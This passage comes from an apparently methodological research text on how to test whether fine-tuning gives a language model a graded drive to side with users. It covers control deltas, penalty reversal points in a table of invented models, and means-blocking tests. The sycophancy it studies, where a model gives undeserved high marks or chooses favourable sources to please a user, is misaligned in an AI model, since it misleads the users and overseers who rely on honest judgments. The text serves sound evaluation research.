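In this example, sharpening makes agreement less likely because the base model is more likely to disagree than agree. The ordinary curve therefore understates the effect of the tilt. It would overstate the effect on a prompt where the base model was more likely to agree.

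Comparing entropies leads to the same conclusion without an estimate of c. The tuned model's entropy is 1.07 nats, which the base model reaches at a temperature of about 0.76. At that temperature, the base model agrees only 17% of the time. *Beyond Distribution Matching* used this kind of matched-entropy test, but to compare two fine-tuning methods.

Sweeping λ and temperature together is a useful check on the separate scaling. Dividing the scaled log-probabilities by T gives the base model an exponent of (1 + λc)/T and the tilt a multiplier of λ/T. Choosing T = 1 + λc keeps the exponent at 1, so any remaining change in agreement comes from the tilt. With c = 0.5, however, the tilt's multiplier approaches 2 as λ grows but never exceeds it, a limit that setting a and t directly avoids.

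This reasoning depends on choosing neutral replies correctly. If training also taught the model to ask for sources, the 8 to 1 odds would partly reflect that training, and the estimate of c would be too high.

### Control deltas

Even a delta made of random numbers gives a smooth curve when scaled, so the experimenter needs to know how large an effect to expect from a delta that carries no trained preference. One control is to run the same fine-tuning twice with different random seeds and subtract one result from the other. Both runs train the model to side with the user, so the subtraction cancels most of that preference and leaves the differences caused by the seeds.

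Another control repeats the preference training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The model trains on the same text for the same number of steps, but without a consistent preference to learn. Any sharpening or change in style that still appears is a general effect of this kind of training.

The experimenter can also add random noise to the weights or logits. This is the easiest control to make, but also the easiest for a trained delta to outperform, because random changes to weights mostly damage a model. If a delta has a larger effect than the noise, that is only weak evidence that it favours the user's side in particular.

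A control delta should move the model as far from the base model as the trained delta does. Using the same λ for both doesn't guarantee this, so it is better to match their KL divergence from the base model, which Reichherzer and colleagues used to put six fine-tunes on one scale. If the trained delta were no different in kind from 19 matched controls, it would have the largest effect only one time in 20. The comparison should also cover individual prompts. A random delta should increase agreement with the user on about half of them, while a drive to side with the user should increase it on nearly all those where the model has an opportunity to agree.

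### Finding the price of agreement

The experimenter can introduce competition by penalizing agreement and raising the penalty until the model is equally likely to agree or disagree. Suppose the model is also playing a game and loses k points each time it agrees. The table shows four invented models, starting with a base model that agrees more than half the time when k = 0.

| Model | Log-odds of agreeing at a cost of k points | Agreement when free | Cost at which the choice reverses |
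|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 − 0.5k | 73% | 2 points |
| Sharpened to the power 2 | 2 − k | 88% | 2 points |
| Tilted towards agreeing | 2.5 − 0.5k | 92% | 5 points |
| Less responsive to points | 1 − 0.2k | 73% | 5 points |

When agreeing carries no penalty, the sharpened and tilted models look almost the same. But sharpening multiplies the attraction of agreeing and the deterrent effect of a penalty by the same number, so the reversal point stays at a penalty of 2 points. The tilt adds only to the attraction, which moves the reversal point to a penalty of 5 points.

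The last row is equivalent to changing the weight on the lever. Fine-tuning might make the model less responsive to points without strengthening its drive to agree, and this too moves the reversal point to 5. Testing a range of point losses separates the two cases, because the less responsive model agrees no more often than the base model when agreeing loses no points. The experimenter should vary k and the tilt multiplier t together, keeping the exponent a at 1, much as Shizgal's group varied the work required and the pulse frequency.

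Points may have little effect on a language model's choices, however many are at stake. It might be better to weigh agreement against something the base model already responds to, such as how plainly false the user's claim is. The experimenter could use a series of claims ranging from slightly doubtful to absurd, and record how false a claim has to be before the model stops agreeing.

A graded drive should produce a fairly consistent trade-off across tasks. In the example, one unit of tilt makes agreement worth 3 more points. If the model's goal is to side with the user, then giving an undeserved high mark or selecting a favourable source should also become worth more, by amounts that reflect how much each action helps the user's side. Decision theorists can derive strengths of preference from large sets of pairwise choices only if the choices are consistent with each other. A habit of saying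 "You're right" would make spoken agreement worth more without changing the marks the model gives.

Requiring perfect consistency would be too strict, since people's desires also have more influence in some circumstances than in others. The shuffled-label controls can help set a reasonable standard. If the reversal points for different tasks move together no more than they do under the controls, there is little reason to attribute the reversals to one drive.

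### Blocking the usual means

A model with a drive towards an end should switch to another means when the usual one stops working. The simplest test is to ban the phrase "You're right" in the decoder, but the result can be misleading. Suppose that in one task the model writes the phrase with probability 60%, gives the user a high mark with probability 10% and makes a neutral comment with probability 30%. If the decoder removes the first option, the softmax raises the high mark to 25% and the neutral comment to 75%. High marks become two and a half times as common, which looks like substitution, but the odds of a high mark against a neutral comment are still 1 to 3.

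A better test would block the means by changing the situation in the prompt rather than the decoder. The prompt could state that the user will see the mark but not the comments. If the tuned model has a drive to side with the user, this change should raise the odds of a high mark relative to a neutral action more than it does in the base model, and the difference should grow with t. If tuning has only made a phrase more likely, there should be no such increase.

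A more demanding version swaps the effects of the two replies. The prompt could explain that a faulty program will display "You're right" to the user as "I disagree", and vice versa. A verbal habit would make the model keep favouring the same words, whereas a drive to side with the user would make it favour "I disagree", and more strongly as t increased. The experimenter should first ask the model what the user will see after each reply, because a failure to switch could otherwise reflect confusion about the fault.

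A successful switch would meet the main requirement of the more careful dispositional theories, that the action depend on what the agent believes it will achieve. It would not by itself show that fine-tuning added the drive, because the base model might also switch if a prompt asked it to support the user. The experimenter should repeat the test on the base model with and without that instruction. If the base model switches only when instructed, and the tuned model switches without the instruction, fine-tuning may have made an existing ability active by default.
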